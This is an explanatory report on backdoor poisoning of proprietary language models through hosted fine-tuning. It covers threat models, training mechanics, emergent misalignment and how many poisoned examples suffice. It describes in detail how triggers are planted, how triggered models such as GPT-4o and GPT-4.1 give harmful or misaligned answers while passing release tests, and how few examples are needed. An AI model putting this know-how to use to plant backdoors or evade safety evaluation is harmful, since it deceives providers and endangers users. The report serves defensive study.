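# Backdoor poisoning through hosted fine-tuning of proprietary AI models, and what providers can do about it

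## Hosted fine-tuning, backdoors and the parties involved

Fine-tuning trains an AI model further on examples of a particular task, so that it handles the task better or writes in a particular style. Several AI companies have sold it as a hosted service for their proprietary language models. A customer uploads examples, the company (the provider) trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the tuned model over the internet. The customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers have tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service. That service will stop taking new jobs on January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

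Hosted fine-tuning keeps the model secret but lets outsiders decide part of what it learns. Someone who controls even some of the uploaded examples may be able to give the tuned model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a particular word, phrase or circumstance). Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor.

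### One job from upload to use

Most of these services offer supervised fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs an input with the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, divides the work into building a dataset, uploading it, creating a job and evaluating the result. During training, the service compares the model's predictions with the example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The procedure treats every example answer as correct, regardless of who wrote it.

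Suppose a travel company wants a model that answers questions in its house style. It collects past exchanges with clients in a file. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the manual for a service that tunes OpenAI's models among others, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends hundreds or thousands. The company controls which exchanges go in, who wrote them, and whether anybody reads them first. The provider receives only the text, so it cannot tell whether the company's staff or a contractor wrote the answers. When the file arrives, the service checks its format, encoding and size.

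The company also chooses the base model, which is the provider's model before the customer's fine-tuning, and can change a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of examples processed before each adjustment to the model, and a multiplier on the size of the adjustments. It controls little else about training. Microsoft's service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model, and the customer has no control over the training code.

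Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two safety checks between the data upload and the model's release. Before training, the service screens the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and the job fails if any of it exceeds a set severity. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks its release if it gives harmful answers too often. OpenAI runs a comparable test across 13 safety categories. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. Microsoft's customers cannot change the thresholds, and the service logs only whether the model is deployable.

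Training takes minutes to hours. During that time, the company can watch the loss, which falls as the model's predictions get closer to the example answers, and the percentage of tokens the model predicts correctly. It can also have the service compute both on a separate validation file. The curves help the company spot a badly chosen setting, but they are poor evidence about backdoors, because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a model without one if the validation file contains no trigger.

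Once the tuned model passes, the company gets an identifier for it, deploys it, and has its website send clients' questions to that identifier. The company writes the system message (standing instructions that accompany each question) and sees its own application's traffic. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that a customer cannot download the tuned model, which is available exclusively for that customer's use. Each request therefore runs on machines that the provider manages.

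Security researchers call the customer's position black-box access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as the ability to upload data and observe outputs, and lists it as one of several positions an attacker may work from. The provider can inspect the model but may not know what the application is for or where the examples came from, while the customer knows both but cannot inspect the model. Jin and colleagues worry about a dishonest provider, who could skimp on the training or plant a backdoor of its own, and they propose verifiable records of the computation that a customer could audit. Such records would show that the provider trained on the agreed data, but not whether that data was clean.

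### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoor poisoning in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. Researchers added digital stickers to pictures of stop signs in the training data, which caused specific misclassifications. The review distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also interferes with the training procedure. In a hosted service, only the provider has access to the training procedure, so customers and their suppliers are limited to data poisoning.

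*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar trained small open models, mainly SmolLM2, to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima. In one of every eight training examples, Khilar put a fixed phrase, "Quartz ledger:", before the question and changed the target answer to match the user's guess. The trained model still answers Lima without the phrase, but answers Quito when the phrase comes before the question.

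The altered examples are the poisoned examples. Their absolute number is the poison count, and their percentage of all training examples is the poison share, 12.5% in this case. Two further numbers describe how well the backdoor works:

- The attack success rate is the percentage of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Khilar used 96 such prompts per model and counted those on which the model followed the wrong suggestion. A rate near 1.00, or 100%, means that the phrase worked practically every time.
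- Clean accuracy is the percentage of test inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. Khilar's models scored about 0.88, so they got roughly 84 of 96 ordinary questions right.

Khilar treats 0.88 as the normal accuracy for these models, so the missing 12% is not due to the backdoor. A well-hidden backdoor does not change a model's accuracy on ordinary questions. An attacker needs both that accuracy and the backdoor's success rate to be high, because the model's owner would investigate if it started to get ordinary questions wrong. With 96 prompts, each one is worth about a percentage point, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 97%, so small differences between published rates of this kind mean little.

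A third measure, near-trigger accuracy, is the percentage of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger that do not set off the planted behaviour. It matters because a backdoor that responds to loosely similar phrases is easier to find by accident. Khilar thinks it plausible that training in one trigger makes close variants work too. The capital-cities data also included decoys, which are prefixes that share some of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers. Khilar added them to make the trigger harder to recover, because a detection method that only registers an unusual prefix may return a decoy instead.

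A tester has almost no chance of guessing the trigger phrase. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four, so there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences of that length. The tester also would not know the length, or even that the trigger was a phrase. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) uses the year stated in the prompt as a trigger, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional style of the writing. Khilar's method searches the weights for traces of the trigger without running the suspect model, but in a hosted service only the provider could do this search.

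### How ordinary harmful fine-tuning differs

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Most research on the safety of hosted services concerns this problem, usually called harmful fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences, describes the standard scenario, in which users upload data that is partly harmful, and the provider trains on it, hosts the resulting model and is fully responsible for its safety. Users need not intend harm. *Antibody* (2026) allows for harmful examples that users include unintentionally, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that even data without explicitly harmful content can weaken a model's safety training. Bowen and colleagues add the case of a company that wants an even-handed model for editing news articles but carelessly selects training articles that favour one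 side.

In all of these cases, the harmful behaviour needs no trigger. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests whoever asks and however they phrase them, so a provider can find the problem by sending it a few hundred such requests and counting the refusals. That test no longer works with a backdoor, because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model. Without the trigger, the backdoored model was about as safe as the base model on a benchmark covering 11 categories of harm. With the trigger, it gave harmful answers, though less often than a model tuned on harmful examples alone, so the attack was weaker but easier to conceal. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, but Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting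 Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, found much the same pattern in a set of attacks that also covered GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The malicious models looked relatively safe under direct questioning, and several gave harmful answers only when the tester used the attacker's form of input.

The two problems overlap, since a trigger may cause a model to answer dangerous requests. But the triggered behaviour may also have nothing to do with refusals. For example, the model might agree with a user's false claim that Quito is the capital of Peru. This breaks no content rule, and a harm benchmark would miss it even if every prompt contained the trigger.

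### Who attacks whom

The person who plants the poisoned examples may be the account holder or someone else. A provider that finds something odd in a fine-tuning job needs to know which, because it can ask the customer for help only if the customer is not the attacker.

The first case is an account holder who wants a model that breaks the provider's rules. Egler and colleagues study this situation, in which the adversary uploads a dataset, receives a tuned model and then questions it for harmful purposes. Because providers test tuned models before release, the adversary has a reason to hide the harmful behaviour behind a trigger, pass the test and use the trigger afterwards. Without that testing, plain harmful fine-tuning would be enough. The harm falls on whoever the account holder uses the model to target, and on the provider, which may face legal liability. Only the provider is in a position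 to notice the backdoor, since the attacker is the model's only user. It can examine the dataset, the base model and the tuned model, but it should expect no cooperation from the customer, whose explanations for strange data may be false.

An honest customer may also get poisoned data from a dishonest supplier. The travel company might have too few exchanges of its own and buy some, or pay a contractor to write the answers. *P2P* (2025), another paper on defences, describes customers who receive poisoned data when they rely on third-party datasets or outsource annotation. Bowen and colleagues consider an attacker with no business relationship at all, who posts poisoned text on the web where model developers are likely to collect it. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), the attacker may publish either a poisoned dataset or a model already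 tuned on one, and advertise its good performance. Hosted services are partly open to poisoned models, since Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of a tuned model between subscriptions and start new training from an earlier tuned model.

A data supplier has less power than an account holder. The attacker in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* contributes a small fraction of the data, has no influence over the training settings, and cannot change the inputs that the finished model receives. The attacker must therefore either type the trigger into the application as an ordinary user or choose one that occurs naturally in other people's messages, such as an emotional tone. The paper's experiments used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that the victim tunes independently, so they are better evidence of how the attack works than of whether it would succeed against a large hosted model.

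The backdoor here harms the customer and its users, and both might notice it. Users might get odd answers, and the customer might spot something wrong when reading the data it bought. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Homeopathic Learning* that judging training examples one at a time can underestimate the backdoor that the whole dataset produces. The customer also has strong reason to help the provider investigate. It can say who supplied each batch, what a correct answer would be, and whether an odd pattern in the data has an innocent explanation. It would presumably rather delay a launch than release a compromised product.

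The remaining possibility is an account holder who builds a backdoored application and offers it to the public. For example, the travel company itself might be dishonest and train its assistant to give sound advice except when a question has a particular feature, in which case the assistant steers the client to an overpriced partner. The company could get the same effect by writing the instruction into the system message, but any investigator who saw the message could read it. A backdoor in the weights is much harder to find, and the company can show a reviewer a model that answers test questions perfectly.

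The victims are the application's users, who never agreed to the risk. They have little chance of detecting the backdoor because each sees only a handful of answers and has no other version of the model to compare them with. The account holder knows about the backdoor and will obstruct any search for it. Only the provider is left to find it, and its release tests may not cover this kind of harm. Recommending overpriced hotels falls outside the four kinds of harmful content in Microsoft's evaluation. To catch this backdoor, the provider would have to find out what the fine-tuning changed and then judge whether the application's users would object.

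## How poisoned examples produce triggered behaviour

Ordinary training is enough to plant a backdoor. The triggered behaviour appears because the model learns to fit both the poisoned examples and the clean ones.

### Fitting clean and poisoned examples together

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is high when the model considers the example answers improbable. For one example with input x and answer y, the standard loss is

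ℓ(x, y) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y<sub>t</sub> is the answer's t-th token, and p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives that token after the input and the earlier tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Fendley and colleagues write a poisoned dataset as a clean part plus a poisoned part. Divided the same way, the loss over the whole dataset is

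L(θ) = Σ<sub>clean</sub> ℓ(x, y) + Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> ℓ(x, y)

The training code processes clean and poisoned examples as a single list, with no record of which are which. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss across all of them.

Khilar's capital-cities data, in which one example in eight contains the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and gives the user's wrong guess as the answer, shows which weights those are. Suppose for simplicity that every question is about Peru, every user guesses Quito, and each answer is a single token. A model that always answers Lima has almost no loss on the clean examples but a very large loss on the poisoned ones. A model that ignores the phrase does best by giving Lima a probability of 7/8 and Quito 1/8, for an average loss of about 0.38 (using natural logarithms). A model that answers Quito after the phrase and Lima otherwise can bring the loss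 on both kinds of example close to zero. Only the phrase separates the two kinds, so the model has to use it to fit both.

Training reaches this solution in small steps. Suppose the base model initially gives Lima a probability of 99%. With this loss, each example raises the score of its target answer in proportion to how far that answer's probability falls short of 1. The shortfall is 0.01 for a clean example and 0.99 for a poisoned one, so at first one poisoned example has about 14 times the effect of seven clean ones combined. Part of the resulting change makes Quito more likely whether or not the phrase is present. This raises the loss on clean examples, so further training on them counteracts it. The rest of the change links Quito to the phrase. No clean example contains the phrase, so the clean examples don't counteract that link, and it keeps growing.

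In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) offer a similar hypothesis for their experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They suggest that a model fits bad examples partly by changing its behaviour in general and partly by learning to behave differently in certain contexts. Adding clean data reduces the general change but may not remove the context-specific one. If they are right, a customer who dilutes bad data with good data may make the bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

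In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced what a trigger does inside Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers had planted harmless Latin phrases during pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). The phrases make the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers copied internal activations from runs with the real phrase into runs with a fake one and checked which copies brought back the switch. Information about the phrase formed within the first quarter of the layers. The researchers also compared attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Three to six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary choice of language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. Disabling the shared heads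 disrupted German, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. Both findings could be true if the signal takes its own route through the middle layers before reaching the ordinary language heads. Neither paper shows that a harmful backdoor added by fine-tuning works this way, and Lasnier and colleagues leave the question of harmful backdoors open.

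### Why upload access is enough

An attacker who supplies poisoned examples controls one of the two sums in the loss. The provider supplies everything else, including the calculation of how each weight should change, so the attacker does not need to know the weights or even the model's size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) assumes an attacker with only this much access.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used OpenAI's public interface to give GPT-3.5 Turbo one backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests and another that made it switch languages. They also ran the harmful-request experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that they could train themselves. The Llama model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, and its scores on standard benchmarks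 hardly changed. Its clean training data included refusals of harmful requests, so it had been directly trained to refuse them without the trigger. In both models, attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The poisoned answers do not have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues found that training on harmless answers could make some open models comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present, while GPT-3.5 Turbo only agreed to the request and then stopped.

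A provider can still reject the data before training or block the model afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's service without its safety filters, through a programme for researchers, so their results show how training on such data affects a model, but not whether a normal customer could get the data accepted. Egler and colleagues report that their malicious jobs evaded the existing defences.

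### Why ordinary tests miss the backdoor

Suppose a fraction q of test inputs contains the trigger, and that the model answers those correctly whenever the planted behaviour fails to appear. The test score is then roughly

score = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × (1 − attack success rate)

If no test input contains the trigger, the score equals clean accuracy, whether the backdoor works every time or never. Even if a few inputs contain the trigger by chance, the score barely changes. With a clean accuracy of 88%, a backdoor that always works and a trigger in one of every 1,000 inputs, the score falls to 87.9%, too small a drop to notice.

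Egler and colleagues use a safety benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. If a trigger occurred naturally in one message out of 10,000, a benchmark of that size would have about a 3% chance of containing it.

Customers often validate a model on data set aside from their own dataset, which can also mislead them. If the dataset is poisoned and they draw the validation file at random, some of its inputs will contain the trigger. The reference answers for those inputs are the attacker's, so the comparison counts the planted behaviour as correct, and the backdoored model may even score higher than a clean one.

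In two of Egler and colleagues' audits, fine-tuned models gave harmful answers far more often when given a particular system message from the training data, which works much like a trigger. A tuned GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 31% of the benchmark's prompts with that message and to fewer than 1% with an ordinary one. For a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 84% and 10%. The GPT-3.5 Turbo base model gave no harmful answers even with the special message, so the fine-tuning was responsible. A larger benchmark without the message would only have measured the low rates more precisely. The auditing agent found the high rates because it could read the training data and copy the message from it.

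### The triggered emergent misalignment experiment

In these examples, the trigger produces roughly the behaviour that the attacker trained in. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. OpenAI describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The fine-tuned model's first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

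In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

The researchers also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither kind became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues concluded that insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the request gives an innocent reason for it.

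In the triggered version of the experiment, the training examples contain insecure code only when a trigger string is present. Egler and colleagues rebuilt this version on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and found that the model evades generic safety benchmarks but reliably gives harmful answers when the trigger is present. It is harder to review than a model that only writes bad code when triggered, because its harmful answers extend to subjects other than programming, even though its training data is about programming. A reviewer who tests only its programming would underestimate the danger.

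Dubiński and colleagues used the same insecure code to measure how differently tuned models behave with and without a cue. They trained the models on a mix of the code and ordinary, helpful conversations, without planting a trigger. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. Finally, they repeated the questions with a system message that asked for the answer in a code-like format. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

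| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Without the coding cue | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

One GPT-4o model gave about three misaligned answers out of 800 (0.4%) without the coding format and about 178 out of 800 (22.3%) with it. When GPT-4o is trained on insecure code alone, it gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a coding context and 65% with one, according to the same paper. The prompts differed somewhat between these experiments, so the comparison is rough, but replacing a tenth of the data with ordinary conversations seems to have removed nearly all of the misalignment that appears without the cue, while leaving a good deal of it when the cue is present. Nobody intended the coding format to be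 a trigger, but the models learned it as one because it distinguished the bad examples from the good ones.

The control models can also give misaligned answers when questions resemble their training requests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with legitimate requests and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions to resemble those requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The legitimate requests had apparently become a cue for GPT-4.1 that the standard questions lacked.

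### Triggers that never appeared in the training data

The loss depends only on the training inputs, so the model's response to other inputs depends on how it generalises. Inputs that appear nowhere in the dataset may therefore set off a backdoor. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues report that a model can infer a general pattern from its training examples and respond to a trigger that fits the pattern but is absent from the data. They call this an inductive backdoor.

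Dubiński and colleagues showed how far a cue can spread from the original examples. They tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked pairs of questions unrelated to recipes. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When a user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned, compared with none for the general version of the question. These rates are low, but the cue had widened from fish recipes to the sea in general, and no single word or phrase would have revealed it.

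The cue can also vary between models trained on the same data. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset from the inductive-backdoors paper. In some of its examples, the answers match details of Adolf Hitler's life and the questions share a formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on this dataset behaved normally unless the prompt included that instruction. When it did, they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

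The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy that adds a system message during training to make the odd answers look like something the user requested. They tested the resulting models with the formatting instruction in place. Without a system message, the persona mostly disappeared in nine of the ten models. It came back with the training message, and also with messages that resembled it, shared a few words with it or asked for the opposite. The models had learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, yet with one innocuous message about being funny, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

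Searching the dataset for repeated or unusual strings is still worthwhile, since many backdoors use a fixed phrase, but finding none does not rule out a trigger. The reviewer also needs to work out what the suspicious examples have in common, such as a subject, format, role or historical period, and try prompts that extend the pattern beyond the data. Because two training runs can produce different triggers, the reviewer has to test the model that the customer will deploy.

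A provider is fairly well placed to find the cues that trigger the behaviour because it can start from the dataset. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone without the poisoned data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that trying every possibility may be impractical.

### Published demonstrations on proprietary models

The demonstrations in the table below all use OpenAI models that are now old or close to retirement. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on October 23, 2026, and will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. Only active existing customers can start new tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. Microsoft planned to keep GPT-4o open for tuning until at least the end of September 2026 and to run the tuned models until March 31, 2027. The training loss works the same way in newer models, so there is good reason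 to expect that they can learn backdoors too, but the success rates may be quite different.

| Model | Behaviour set off by the trigger or cue | Year and source | Open to tuning through OpenAI in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers | 2023, Qi and colleagues (history) | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers; switching language | 2025, Souly and colleagues | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Agreement without harmful content | 2025, Tan and colleagues | No |
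| GPT-4o | Harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code | 2025, Betley and colleagues; rebuilt by Egler and colleagues | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hitler persona and misaligned answers | 2025, Betley and colleagues | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers in contexts that resemble the bad training data (no deliberate trigger) | 2026, Dubiński and colleagues | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |

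## How success depends on the number and share of poisoned examples

Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.5% of a dataset of 10,000. If a backdoor works only when a certain share of the data is poisoned, say 5%, an attacker needs 500 poisoned examples for the larger dataset and 5,000 for a dataset of 100,000, so a customer can protect a model by adding clean data. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, say 50, the attack works on all three datasets and adding clean data doesn't prevent it.

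The difference between the number and the share of poisoned examples matters most for large jobs. A contractor who writes 1% of the training examples contributes 10 to a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 to a dataset of 100,000. If only the number matters, the contractor might fail to poison the small dataset but easily poison the large one. Souly and colleagues argue that success depends on the number, based on tests over a very wide range of dataset sizes. Later experiments mostly support this for simple backdoors, but the number needed varies from a few dozen to about a thousand, and for at least one kind of poison the share matters more.

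### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues started with pretraining, where the amount of clean data varies most. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text so that the model would write gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect by the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is improbable. The output was noticeably garbled if the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50.

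With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model, yet the result was much the same. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

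A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The researchers resumed pretraining from a saved copy and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with different shares reached similar success rates once they had processed the same number of poisoned examples. The researchers also gave the same poisoned data to copies saved about a quarter of the way through the model's original training, halfway through and near the end. All three learned the backdoor equally fast, so more clean training had not made the model harder to poison.

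### Dose curves in fine-tuning

Customers of a hosted service have no influence over pretraining, so the fine-tuning results are closer to their situation. For the harmful-request backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then searched for a simple equation that fits the results. With n examples in total and a poison count of k, the attack success rate is approximately

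0.86 × n<sup>−r</sup>, where r = 0.86<sup>k</sup>

As k grows, r shrinks towards zero and n<sup>−r</sup> approaches 1, so the size of the dataset has less and less effect. The table gives values calculated from the equation.

| Poison count | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

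The success rate changes a lot with the number of poisoned examples (rows) but little with the size of the dataset (columns). Poisoning 1% of a dataset gives a success rate of 19% when the dataset has 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, but 86% when it has 10,000, 100 of them poisoned. Fifty poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, a share of 0.05%, give a success rate nearly as high as 100 in 10,000.

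Solving the equation for k shows how little protection clean data gives. To reach a success rate s, the attacker needs

k = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/s)] / 0.151

The number of poisoned examples required depends on the dataset's size, n, only through the logarithm of its logarithm, ln ln n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises ln ln n from 1.93 to 2.44, which adds between three and four poisoned examples, whatever the target.

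The equation summarizes the data and is not derived from theory. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit about as well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The equation also cannot give a success rate above 86%, but one model they examined more closely complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger. That model was trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, and both measures stayed high in the other runs.

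GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. The researchers tested the language-switching backdoor with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker here because the researchers ran most settings only two or three times, and most of those with 100,000 examples only once. Their equation for this model predicts that the attack reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples, well below what they measured. These results are therefore better evidence that dataset size matters little than of how many poisoned examples the attack needs.

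For the harmful-request backdoor, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training procedure. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. When the researchers varied it on GPT-3.5 Turbo with datasets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

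Tan and colleagues found a similar threshold with their own backdoor. In Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the success rate rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off, with little difference between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it levelled off at about 80% with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same threshold for agreeing to a request, but gave almost no harmful answers with up to 400 poisoned examples. A published threshold therefore means little without a definition of success, because a number of poisoned examples that reliably produces one response may have no effect on another.

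*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a comparable number for a trigger based on input length. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was 91%. Three kinds of backdoor thus worked with fewer than 100 poisoned examples. Someone reading a random sample of a large dataset could easily miss all of them.

### Training steps that contain poison

Each training step adjusts the weights based on an average over one batch of examples. If m of the B examples in a batch are poisoned, they contribute a fraction m/B of that average. Summed over all of training, the poisoned examples contribute k/B, where k is their total number, regardless of which batches they fall into. On this rough calculation, how far the poison moves the model depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on the total number of examples.

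In the Pythia experiments, however, the distribution of the poisoned examples also made some difference. Souly and colleagues varied how many batches contained poisoned examples and what share of those batches they made up, from 10% to 50%. When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 5,120 poisoned examples are spread over 50 steps at a 10% share, but only 10 steps at 50%.

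A plausible reason is that the training code computes the effect of every example in a batch before it changes any weights, so the second poisoned example in a batch largely repeats what the first contributed. By the next batch, the weights have changed, and a poisoned example can correct whatever the model still gets wrong. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on more concentrated poison needed more examples but slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues leave the hypothesis for others to test.

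Fine-tuning datasets usually contain so little poison that the count and the number of poisoned steps are nearly the same. Suppose a service processes 32 examples per step and shuffles 50 poisoned examples into the data:

| Examples in total | Poison share | Steps in one pass | Steps with at least one poisoned example (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 31 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 313 | 46 |
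| 100,000 | 0.05% | 3,125 | 50 |

The share falls by a factor of 100 while the number of poisoned steps doubles. If only those steps mattered, adding clean data would slightly help the attacker. The fitted curves slope slightly the other way, so clean data probably has a weak effect of its own that outweighs the benefit of spreading the poisoned examples over more steps. The language-switching experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot separate the two explanations, because each step contained a single example.

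Repeated passes through the training data complicate comparisons of poison counts between papers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass, so the model trained on each poisoned example once. With five passes, 100 poisoned examples produce up to 500 training steps that include poisoned data.

The order of the data also matters. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the dataset. At the start it was mostly ineffective, because later training on clean data weakens the backdoor. At the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not, and more were needed in a dataset of 10,000 examples than in one of 1,000. The researchers have no good explanation for this difference, but suspect that the clean training changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison at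 the end failed altogether, because the last adjustments to the weights were tiny. The finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters therefore applies to shuffled data.

### Larger models

Bowen and colleagues compared 24 open models to see whether larger models resist a fixed number of poisoned examples better or learn from them faster. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They are now old, but they cover a wider range of sizes than the other experiments here. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and training went through it five times. The researchers scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had learned, from 0 to 1, and estimated how the score changed with size.

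Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned data. A model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher after training on answers to harmful requests and about 0.09 higher after training on politically biased text. Neither of these datasets had a trigger. The third dataset planted a year-triggered backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. The difference for that dataset was about 0.06 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

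In the Gemma-2 family, by contrast, larger models appeared to learn less. Without that family, the backdoor result becomes significant after every pass except the first. But leaving out a family because its results look different is a weak basis for a conclusion, and the backdoor data alone gave only slight evidence that larger Gemma-2 models learned less. Bowen and colleagues kept every dataset at 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together, and their results cannot show which mattered.

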